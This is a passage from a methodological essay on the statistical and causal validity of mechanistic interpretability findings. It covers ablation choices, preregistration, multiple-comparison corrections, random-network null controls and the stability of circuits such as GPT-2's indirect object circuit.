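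It is hard to decide what the second run should be, because an attention head has no natural untreated state and its apparent importance depends on what replaces its activity. In a worked example from *The Neuroscience Lens*, another part of Mechanistic Validity, disabling one name mover head lowers the logit difference by about 2.1 when its output is replaced with zeros, 1.2 when it is replaced with the head's average output, and 0.8 when it is replaced with the head's output on a different prompt. A comparison between two input subsets therefore has to use the same replacement for both.

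The rest of the model also reacts to the intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later components partly compensate for disabled heads, and that how much they compensate varies between inputs. The paper compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover, which suggests that the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits too. Similarly, a head could do the same job on two templates but appear unimportant on one of them because its backups work better there. An interaction test would correctly detect that disabling the head has different effects on the two templates, even though the head does the same thing on both.

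### Rerunning the experiment is not replication

A second clinical trial recruits new patients, so its result can differ by chance. Because a model's weights are fixed after training, repeating an experiment with the same prompts and settings should give essentially the same number. Such a repeat checks the code but provides no new evidence about the finding.

A useful replication has to change something about the original study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, proposes checking whether findings are stable across random seeds, method settings, and paraphrases of the prompts. Testing new prompts shows whether a finding extends to other inputs in the same model, and using a new method can show whether the first one created the result. Repeating the study on a new model tests a broader claim about models in general.

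ICEMAN's question about prior evidence is harder to apply to language models. When two trials of a drug disagree about a subgroup effect, the disagreement usually counts against the effect, because both trials involve the same human biology. Two language models, however, may have learned different mechanisms. If a circuit found in GPT-2 small doesn't appear in another model, that counts against a claim about language models in general, but not necessarily against a claim about GPT-2 small.

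### The scale can reverse the result

The choice between logits and probabilities matters for circuits much as the choice between relative and absolute risk does in medicine. Suppose a model must choose between two names, and disabling a head lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0 on template A and from 5 to 3 on template B. The probability of the right name then falls from 73% to 50% on template A and from 99% to 95% on template B. The head's effect is twice as large on B when measured in logits, but almost six times as large on A when measured in probability.

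Schandelmaier and colleagues warn that which subgroup shows the larger effect can depend on how the effect is measured when the characteristic that defines the subgroups also predicts patients' outcomes, as most characteristics do. The equivalent for prompts is the model's confidence before the intervention, which often differs between templates. A prediction that a head will matter more on template A is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the scale for measuring the effect.

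### Several explanations can fit the same model

ICEMAN is a tool for judging whether a treatment's effect differs between patients, and a doctor can use a real difference without knowing its cause. A claim about a circuit usually also includes an account of how the model produces its answers, and different accounts can fit the same experiments. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect object circuit, Méloux and colleagues found alternative circuits with different heads and comparable faithfulness.

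A narrow set of prompts makes this problem worse. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron activates whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It could represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it could represent "male". Prompts that resemble the training text fit both interpretations, however many the researcher tries. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs a prompt that breaks the link, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

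ICEMAN's five questions don't cover tests on prompts where rival explanations predict different results. A claim about a circuit could do well on all five and still give the wrong explanation, so it needs such a test as well.

### Proposals made for neural networks

Interpretability researchers have made their own proposals for judging how far a finding generalises. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a claim about one model to another. Trott lists five ways in which two circuits can correspond:

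- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit in similar layers.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activity.

For Trott, matching function is probably the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same, and the other kinds of match add confidence.

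Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine random seeds each. The heads appeared at a similar stage in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

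This was a deliberately easy case, with simple heads and models trained on the same data. The experiment also didn't test function, because Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions. And the proposal is mainly about models and mentions prompts only as a possible further source of variation. But the same comparisons could be useful for two templates in a single model. Position would then be more informative, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary between models, but a given head stays the same across prompts.

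*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, focuses on the wording of claims. It separates three kinds of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. If a researcher can predict refusals from the model's internal activity, the activity contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the tested prompts, but not that the activity is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). A claim about what would have made the model refuse one particular prompt needs even stronger evidence.

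In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. In audits of 10 and 30 papers for *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found no section dedicated to the assumptions under which the experiments would support the causal claims.

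Joshi and colleagues would accept a general claim if the researcher specified the quantity being measured and the intervention, and showed that the evidence ruled out explanations that would give a different answer. They also want researchers to state the conditions under which an effect should carry over to other inputs. This standard is demanding and not yet a practical test. They list it as an open question whether such conditions can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

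On a more pragmatic view, researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success is informative only if it depends on something that also holds beyond those tasks. Their reply is a good one when the tasks all use similar prompts, because rival explanations may predict the same success on all of them.

Mechanistic Validity is easier to apply because it sets numerical thresholds. It has about 27 criteria, most borrowed from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory. To pass its robustness test, a circuit's effect must shrink by no more than 30% across at least two prompt variants, and the circuit must be identifiable in another model of the same family. As with ICEMAN, weak answers limit the overall verdict. The framework rates the indirect object circuit "causally suggestive" overall but "weak" on whether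 it generalises beyond the conditions tested.

The framework's thresholds and grades shouldn't be taken too literally. A circuit counts as selective if its effect on its own task is more than three times its effect on another task, but the framework's discussion of pharmacology cites a convention that treats any ratio below ten as unselective. *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the top grade, "Validated", but *Case Studies* gives that grade to two findings, limited to toy models.

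The three proposals can lead to different conclusions about the same evidence. Suppose a circuit from GPT-2 small keeps three quarters of its effect on two paraphrases of the original template, and researchers also identify it in GPT-2 medium. It would pass Mechanistic Validity's robustness test. Trott would mainly ask whether the components do the same job in both models, which is possible even if their positions differ. Joshi and colleagues would accept a claim about the effect on the tested prompts, but would want a reason to expect the same result on a new kind of prompt.

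Researchers also disagree about what has to stay the same. Mechanistic Validity suggests one matching criterion, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, with a threshold of 0.4. Two circuits of 26 heads each, with 13 in common, would score 13/39, or 0.33, and fail. But Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. Before testing a circuit on new prompts, a researcher should therefore specify whether the claim is about particular heads or the procedure they carry out, because a change of heads could refute the first claim without refuting the second.

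## Was the finding predicted before the prompts were chosen?

In ICEMAN, a finding gets the best rating on direction only if the investigators correctly predicted the direction in an earlier protocol. Interpretability researchers rarely have a protocol. An experiment on a small model may take minutes, so they can change the prompts or the measurements many times before writing anything up. Each change may be reasonable, but a researcher who keeps whichever version looks best will tend to find a circuit that fits those prompts better than it fits the model's behaviour in general.

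### Choices in a typical circuit study

A study like Wang and colleagues' on indirect objects involves at least eight choices that the results can influence. In the table, "corrupted input" means the second prompt, which supplies the replacement activity for patching.

| Choice | How results can influence it | What to write down first |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Dropping behaviours that give no clear circuit | The behaviour and the models |
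| Template | Keeping the sentence patterns that work best | The patterns, and the wider set they stand for |
| Filter | Removing prompts on which the circuit does badly | A rule based only on the unmodified model's answers |
| Corrupted input | Trying several until patching gives a clear picture | What should differ between the two prompts |
| Ablation | Trying several methods and reporting one | One method, or a commitment to report all of them |
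| Metric | Switching between logits, probabilities and accuracy | One main metric |
| Circuit size | Adding components until the score looks good | A size, or a threshold for including a component |
| Examples in figures | Showing the clearest prompts | A random draw |

With only two options for each choice, there are already 256 possible versions of the study.

Some of these choices have good reasons. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the model gets right, because a circuit for producing the right name can explain little about prompts where the model produces the wrong one. For a similar reason, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, selected prompts on which their model was fairly accurate. But filtering narrows the claim. If a model answers 60% of the prompts correctly and the researcher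 studies only those, the finding doesn't cover the other 40%, and readers need to know that the researcher removed them.

Readers also can't judge choices that a paper doesn't report, such as the steering strengths in a well-known experiment on rhyme. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a form on which researchers state how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. It says that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not necessarily wrong, but that readers should be told. The form is for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, but nearly all of it would suit a circuit study.

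### How the choice of text created a finding

The neuron in BERT that seemed to detect song titles is an early example of this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues were looking for neurons with a clear meaning, and in a pilot on one collection of text they appeared to find many. When they tried to confirm these meanings on a second collection, many no longer held.

They then studied the effect systematically, using 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They picked neurons at random from BERT's final layer. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

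| What the annotators saw | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, so there is no particular reason to expect it to represent a concept. Yet its top sentences looked just as meaningful as a neuron's. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

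Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so each collection's top sentences come from a different region. Nearby sentences within a region tend to be about similar things, so ten of them will share a topic even if the neuron doesn't represent it. People also see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another reported 1.6.

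Some of the regularities held in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activity increased. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions in BERT do have a general meaning. A researcher with only one collection couldn't have told which ones.

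Later researchers have automated the labelling. Typically, one language model labels a neuron or feature, and another uses the label to predict where the neuron or feature will be active in other text. This is an improvement because the prediction can fail. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data behind such scores, which are regularities in the layout of the examples that the predicting model can use instead of the label. It also reports an overlap between training and test examples in Delphi, a software package for this kind of scoring. A score without these problems would still apply only to the kind of text used for scoring.

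### What a held-out test set can rule out

The usual protection against overfitting, testing a finding on data set aside for that purpose, may not help when that data comes from the same dataset. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had labelled their neuron using half of the Quora questions and tested the label on the other half, the "song titles" label would probably have passed, because both halves contain the same kinds of question.

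Held-out prompts from a circuit's own template have the same limitation. Changing the names and objects can reveal that a circuit depends on the word "Mary" or "apple". But if every sentence in the template begins its second clause with the repeated name, testing whether the circuit works only in that case requires sentences with a different structure.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a more formal protection with a similar limit. They run a circuit-finding method many times, deleting a random part of the dataset each time, and keep only the components that the method selects in nearly every run. They can then guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that these components would stay in the circuit after a small number of changes to the dataset. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the number of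 changes is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With both p and τ at 0.9, r is 4, so the guarantee covers any four additions, deletions or substitutions. A new template changes every prompt, which is far more than the guarantee covers. Experiments provide better evidence that the method helps with new inputs. On image datasets that differed from the original one, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, which suggests that some of the discarded components were specific to the original images.

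### How much the scoring choices matter

Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the indirect object circuit, varying three of the choices behind its 87% score: whether to disable whole heads or only the connections between them, whether to replace the activity with an average or with the activity from one other prompt, and whether to do so at every word or only at the positions that the circuit leaves out.

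These options give eight ways to score the same circuit. Disabling connections gave higher scores than disabling heads, while using another prompt's activity or disabling every position gave lower ones. Some scores were below 0%. Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit specifies both connections and positions, and the version closest to it gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that with one of the other methods, Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have included different connections.

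The score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the circuit recovers 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives their circuit the lower score.

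Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit got 0% of the answers right, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement brought in information about the wrong sport. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed only to find where the model recalls the sport, but someone who saw only that score might have dismissed the circuit.

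The choice of ablation can also make a good search method look bad. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because software compiled its weights from a short program. One connection carries only information about word positions. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that ablation, but replacing it with activity from another prompt preserves the information, so the connection isn't needed. Earlier researchers had judged three search methods against the circuit defined by zeroing, although the methods used activity from other prompts. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the searches and the reference circuit, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

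Mueller and colleagues score every method in their benchmark with the same faithfulness formula, so entrants can't pick a metric after seeing their results. Researchers who publish a circuit outside the benchmark still can. A shared formula also can't determine which ablation is right because, as Miller and colleagues argue, the ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform.

Medicine's closest equivalent is the arbitrary cut point. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial of the breast cancer drug everolimus in which the investigators divided patients by a score for chromosomal instability. They chose the 75th percentile as the cut point because a search had shown that it gave the largest difference between the groups. Even then, the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An interpretability researcher does much the same thing by trying several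 thresholds for including a component in a circuit and reporting the circuit with the best score.

The medical remedies work well for circuit size, because a researcher can report faithfulness at every size, which avoids choosing a cut point, or show that the conclusion holds at several thresholds. They work less well for ablation. Moving a cut point changes which patients are in each group but not what the treatment did to them, whereas changing the ablation method changes the intervention itself. Ablation methods don't lie on a scale, so the researcher has to justify one in advance or report the results of several.

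### Registered predictions and their results

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict an experiment's result before running it. There are still few registered interpretability studies, though several appeared in the second half of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a registered retest of the indirect object circuit.

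The most extensive example is *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), a study of cases in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a long calculation but does the rest correctly. It covered five open models and two tasks, the determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. Agarwal and colleagues used a first batch of 1,000 cases to identify the layers that seemed to write the sign and a direction in the model's activity that represented "minus". They then recorded six predictions for each model, with numerical pass marks, before scoring a second batch of 2,253 cases.

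Of the 29 predictions Agarwal and colleagues could score, 23 passed. The most interesting was that subtracting the "minus" direction in the last quarter of Phi-4's network would correct almost nothing. They predicted this even though the sign appeared to be decided there in at least 97% of the errors they analysed, a clearer location than in any other model. The subtraction changed about 4% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs in the second batch, while the same intervention in Llama-3.3-70B changed 13 of 14 on the integration task. A researcher who had not registered any predictions could easily have left Phi-4 out or blamed the settings.

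The six misses show why the pass marks had to be set first. In one, the predicted effect was absent at the planned layer of Qwen-2.5-72B but appeared one layer later. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a partial rescue, which resembles moving the line from six hours to seven in the piracetam trial. But because they had fixed the layer in advance, they counted the result as a miss, and readers can discount the explanation.

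The second batch apparently came from the same problem generators as the first. Its success therefore shows that the results hold for new matrices and integrals of the same kind, but it doesn't show that they hold for sign errors in general. The predictions also came after the first batch had shown how each model behaved, so they were less likely to fail than predictions from theory alone.

In another registered study, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) made a prediction that failed. They studied Mamba, a kind of language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, and looked for the units that respond most to tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a document. They predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out largely the same units as their own, with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The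 overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, when chance would give about 0.05. Without the registered prediction, they could have reported one measure and left readers to assume that the others agreed. They also chose in advance the threshold for counting a unit as specialised, and checked three other values.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a geometric property of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma and found the reverse of what it had predicted. Anyone who wants to claim the reversed effect needs new evidence.

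### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

A prediction is more informative if it concerns inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. Huang and colleagues made such predictions for five tasks, including indirect object identification, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They located the internal variables, such as whether the answer is the first or second name, that the model uses on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts, for example by rephrasing them or adding typos, and used the same variables to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

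When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names in the indirect object task, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their best method for separating right answers from wrong ones scored 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored at most 0.77. The same method did best in eight of ten such changes. This is good evidence that the variables matter beyond the original prompts. However, Huang and colleagues chose changes that lowered accuracy, so the results may not apply to changes that the model handles easily. The results also concern a general procedure in a newer model, not the 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

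A prediction can succeed even when the causal explanation behind it is wrong. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules gave the same answers on all the training data. One accepted any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. Only new strings such as "))((" could show which rule a model had learned.

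Li and colleagues found that models with attention heads that tracked nesting on the familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. But when Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, some of these models followed the rule more closely than before. In those models, the heads worked against the rule instead of carrying it out, even though their presence was a sign that the model would follow it. On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experiment on those strings alone would have missed the effect.

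A correct prediction on new inputs therefore supports a claim about what the model will do, but showing that a particular head causes that behavior still requires an intervention on those same inputs. These models were tiny and the task was artificial, so it isn't clear how often a correct prediction accompanies a wrong causal claim in large language models.

### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

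Many interpretability researchers would object that nobody can register a hypothesis about a mechanism they haven't discovered yet. Wang and colleagues didn't know that GPT-2 small had backup heads until they disabled the main ones and saw that the model still worked. A rule against unplanned analyses would have prevented both that discovery and the one by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

The objection is right about discovery, but researchers still need to test the result afterwards. In a two-stage study, they explore freely, then freeze the circuit and the scoring method and test them once on new prompts. For the indirect object circuit, a registered prediction might read: "Using the original averaging method, these 26 heads will keep at least 70% of the logit difference on sentences about lending and selling, but less than 40% on sentences with three people." The prediction covers a case where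 the circuit should fail as well as one where it should work, so it can be wrong in two ways. This second stage is also much easier to run than a second clinical trial.

The two stages need clear labels. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which studies whether models compute intermediate values internally, lists every analysis with its status and outcome. One registered test found a gain of 6.4 percentage points on variants of a set of maths problems. This was below the threshold of 8.25, so the paper lists the result as "unclear". An unregistered paper might simply have reported an improvement.

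Researchers can return to exploring after a prediction fails, but they need new data to test what they find. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent their choices in advance, ran its registered test once, on 293 pairs of prompts, and the prediction failed. Further exploration on other data suggested a narrower effect. The paper treats this effect as a new hypothesis that would need a fresh test set, and reports that nobody has begun such a study.

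Registration is also easier to abuse in interpretability than in medicine. A medical trial's results don't exist until patients have been treated, but an interpretability researcher can privately run the test on a public model, see the answer and then register the "prediction". Some researchers have added safeguards. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that simulate fluids, the software blocked access to most of the test sets until the registered plan was in place and unaltered. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), researchers trained extra models from three new random seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication. Both measures still rely partly on trust. It would be safer if someone outside the project wrote the new prompts after the researchers had published their prediction.

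## How many things were tested, and could chance explain the result?

A registered prediction commits a researcher to a few components, but most circuits and features come from a search in which the researcher measures every candidate and reports those that stand out. In ICEMAN, a trial gets the lowest rating on multiplicity if it tests more than about ten effect modifiers without correcting for the number of tests. Even a small language model has far more candidates than that.

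### Counting the tests

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose a researcher disables each head in turn and calls its effect significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If none of the heads matters, about 7 will still pass this test (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Under the Bonferroni correction, a simple method used in clinical trials, each head would need a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

The number of things tested grows quickly as researchers study smaller units and make more comparisons. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers.

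| What the researcher tests | Tests | False positives at the 5% level if nothing matters | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 7 | 0.00035 |
| Those heads on 15 templates, with 3 metrics | 6,480 | 324 | 0.0000077 |
| Those heads, compared between every pair of 15 templates | 15,120 | 756 | 0.0000033 |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 1,625 | 0.0000015 |
| Features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 | 3,686 | 0.00000068 |
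| The same number of features in all 26 layers | 1,916,928 | 95,846 | 0.000000026 |

Only the third row applies to subgroup claims. Fifteen templates make 105 pairs, so a researcher who checks whether any head matters more on one template than on another will find hundreds of apparent differences by chance, even if every head does the same job on every template.

Averaging over more prompts doesn't increase the number of tests, and it helps a real effect pass the corrected threshold. The Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads is a z of about 3.6 instead of 1.96, so the same effect needs roughly 3.3 times as many prompts to pass. For 73,728 features, it needs about 6.4 times as many. But if the extra prompts all come from one template, they provide little evidence about other phrasings. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a similar example, in which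 a million data packets from one simulated network run count as a single observation.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, so it can miss many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This suits a first search for a circuit, where one wrong head among twenty does little harm, but Bonferroni is safer for a claim about one particular head.

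Neither correction accounts for tests the researcher ran but didn't count. They also don't remove effects that are real but too small to matter.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A brain scan consists of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the standard analysis tested each one separately. Because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, it found voxels in the salmon whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations.

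Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a language model. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each layer, they averaged the model's activity over each sentence and found the main directions in which these averages varied. Some of these directions correlated significantly with the labels. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, and they don't expect such weak correlations to survive one.

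They also trained a probe on the random network's activity, and it predicted the labels better than guessing. A correction can't remove this kind of result, because it probably isn't a fluke. Random weights still give each word its own consistent pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The probe would do well on new reviews too, but that wouldn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

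In a larger experiment, researchers trained probes on 1,000 review sentences, using the real BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. When the probe had to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available in the words themselves.

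Some findings hold up when trained layers are compared with random ones. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activity. In Pythia-160M, the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer) already explained about 45% of the variation in these coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings. But it had learned much less than it would seem to have if the probe were compared only with guessing.

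### Computational nulls

A network known to lack the mechanism, put through the same analysis, is a computational null. The p-value is simple to calculate:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the real one. If 3 out of 100 random networks score at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

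This is a problem for researchers who also correct for multiple tests. They would need at least 2,879 random networks to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads. They can use fewer if they compare the real model's best head with the best-scoring head in each random network. This accounts for the search because each random network's best score is also picked from 144 heads.

A model with random weights is only one possible control. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether the information was already in the embeddings. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method finds patterns where none exist, and a partly trained version of the model can show whether the result appeared before the behaviour did. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons are special. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar when they compared BERT's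 neurons with random directions. Several of these controls take at most one run of the model. For circuits, the closest existing practice is the set of hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues ran on published examples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result is a fluke, or changes with the sample, random seed or settings | Corrections, resampling |
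| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Reporting the remaining error |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Interventions that separate them |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement answers a different question | Computational nulls, in many cases |

Two of these apply to the random BERT. Its correlations are estimation errors, and treating its probe's accuracy as evidence of learned sentiment is a mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the most serious of the four because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

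The paper exempts exploration meant to generate hypotheses, which addresses the possible objection that these demands would stifle early work. It is more critical of the view that only usefulness matters, because a method can appear useful on a benchmark even when a random network would have scored just as well.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders need this kind of check more than most methods because they produce thousands of features and researchers tend to show the most interesting ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature, then used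 it to judge whether the highlighted words in other texts really activated the feature. These judgments were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that replaced a word's embedding with new random noise each time the word appeared. A feature can apparently score well even if the network has learned nothing, as long as each word's embedding stays the same.

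Typical features in the random versions responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "small", while one in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spread over different words. The spread increased in the later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random versions. A description like "adjectives describing size" may therefore be fairly accurate about when a feature is active without being evidence that training created a concept of size.

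Two earlier studies had reached more favourable conclusions. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random models at their smallest model sizes. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare, whereas most words are. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof of a learned mechanism. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they allow that an autoencoder might be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

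Korznikov and colleagues made the opposite comparison, keeping the language model trained and randomising part of the autoencoder. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's factual answers. These similar scores count slightly less against autoencoders than they seem to, because one of the three partly random designs allowed each feature's direction to move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

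They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Missing rare features could be a particular problem for narrow findings, since a feature that matters only for a small subset of inputs is likely to be rare.

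### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

Researchers who search for circuits often don't calculate p-values. They score every edge, average the scores over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. Chance affects which edges they keep, so the question is whether another sample of prompts would have produced the same circuit.

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of ten edges each that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67. Mechanistic Validity uses the same ratio, computed on components, to match circuits.

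Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, a popular search method. Patching thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so EAP-IG estimates their effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in activity. The researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.56. They also repeated the search with new prompts from the task's generator and with paraphrases. The results for indirect object identification were:

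| Model | Original prompts, resampled | New prompts from the generator | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The second column is closer to what a reader wants to know, and its results are much better than those in the first, which look alarming. Oddly, resampling old prompts changes the circuit more than drawing new ones. A resampled set has fewer distinct prompts because it contains repeats, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the Llama models, the circuits from resampled prompts also disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, compared with about a fifth for circuits from new prompts, so the search may have failed with the resampled prompts.

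The index also exaggerates changes in small circuits. In a separate test of different settings, the circuits for this task in the Instruct model had only 3 to 12 edges. If a circuit has seven edges, replacing two of them lowers the index to 5/9, or 0.56.

Chance is unlikely to explain any of this overlap, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share less than one edge on average. More plausibly, the sets share a stable core, while other edges score close to the cut-off and move in and out with small changes in the sample. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly, without EAP-IG's approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The faster approximations they tested increased this variation.

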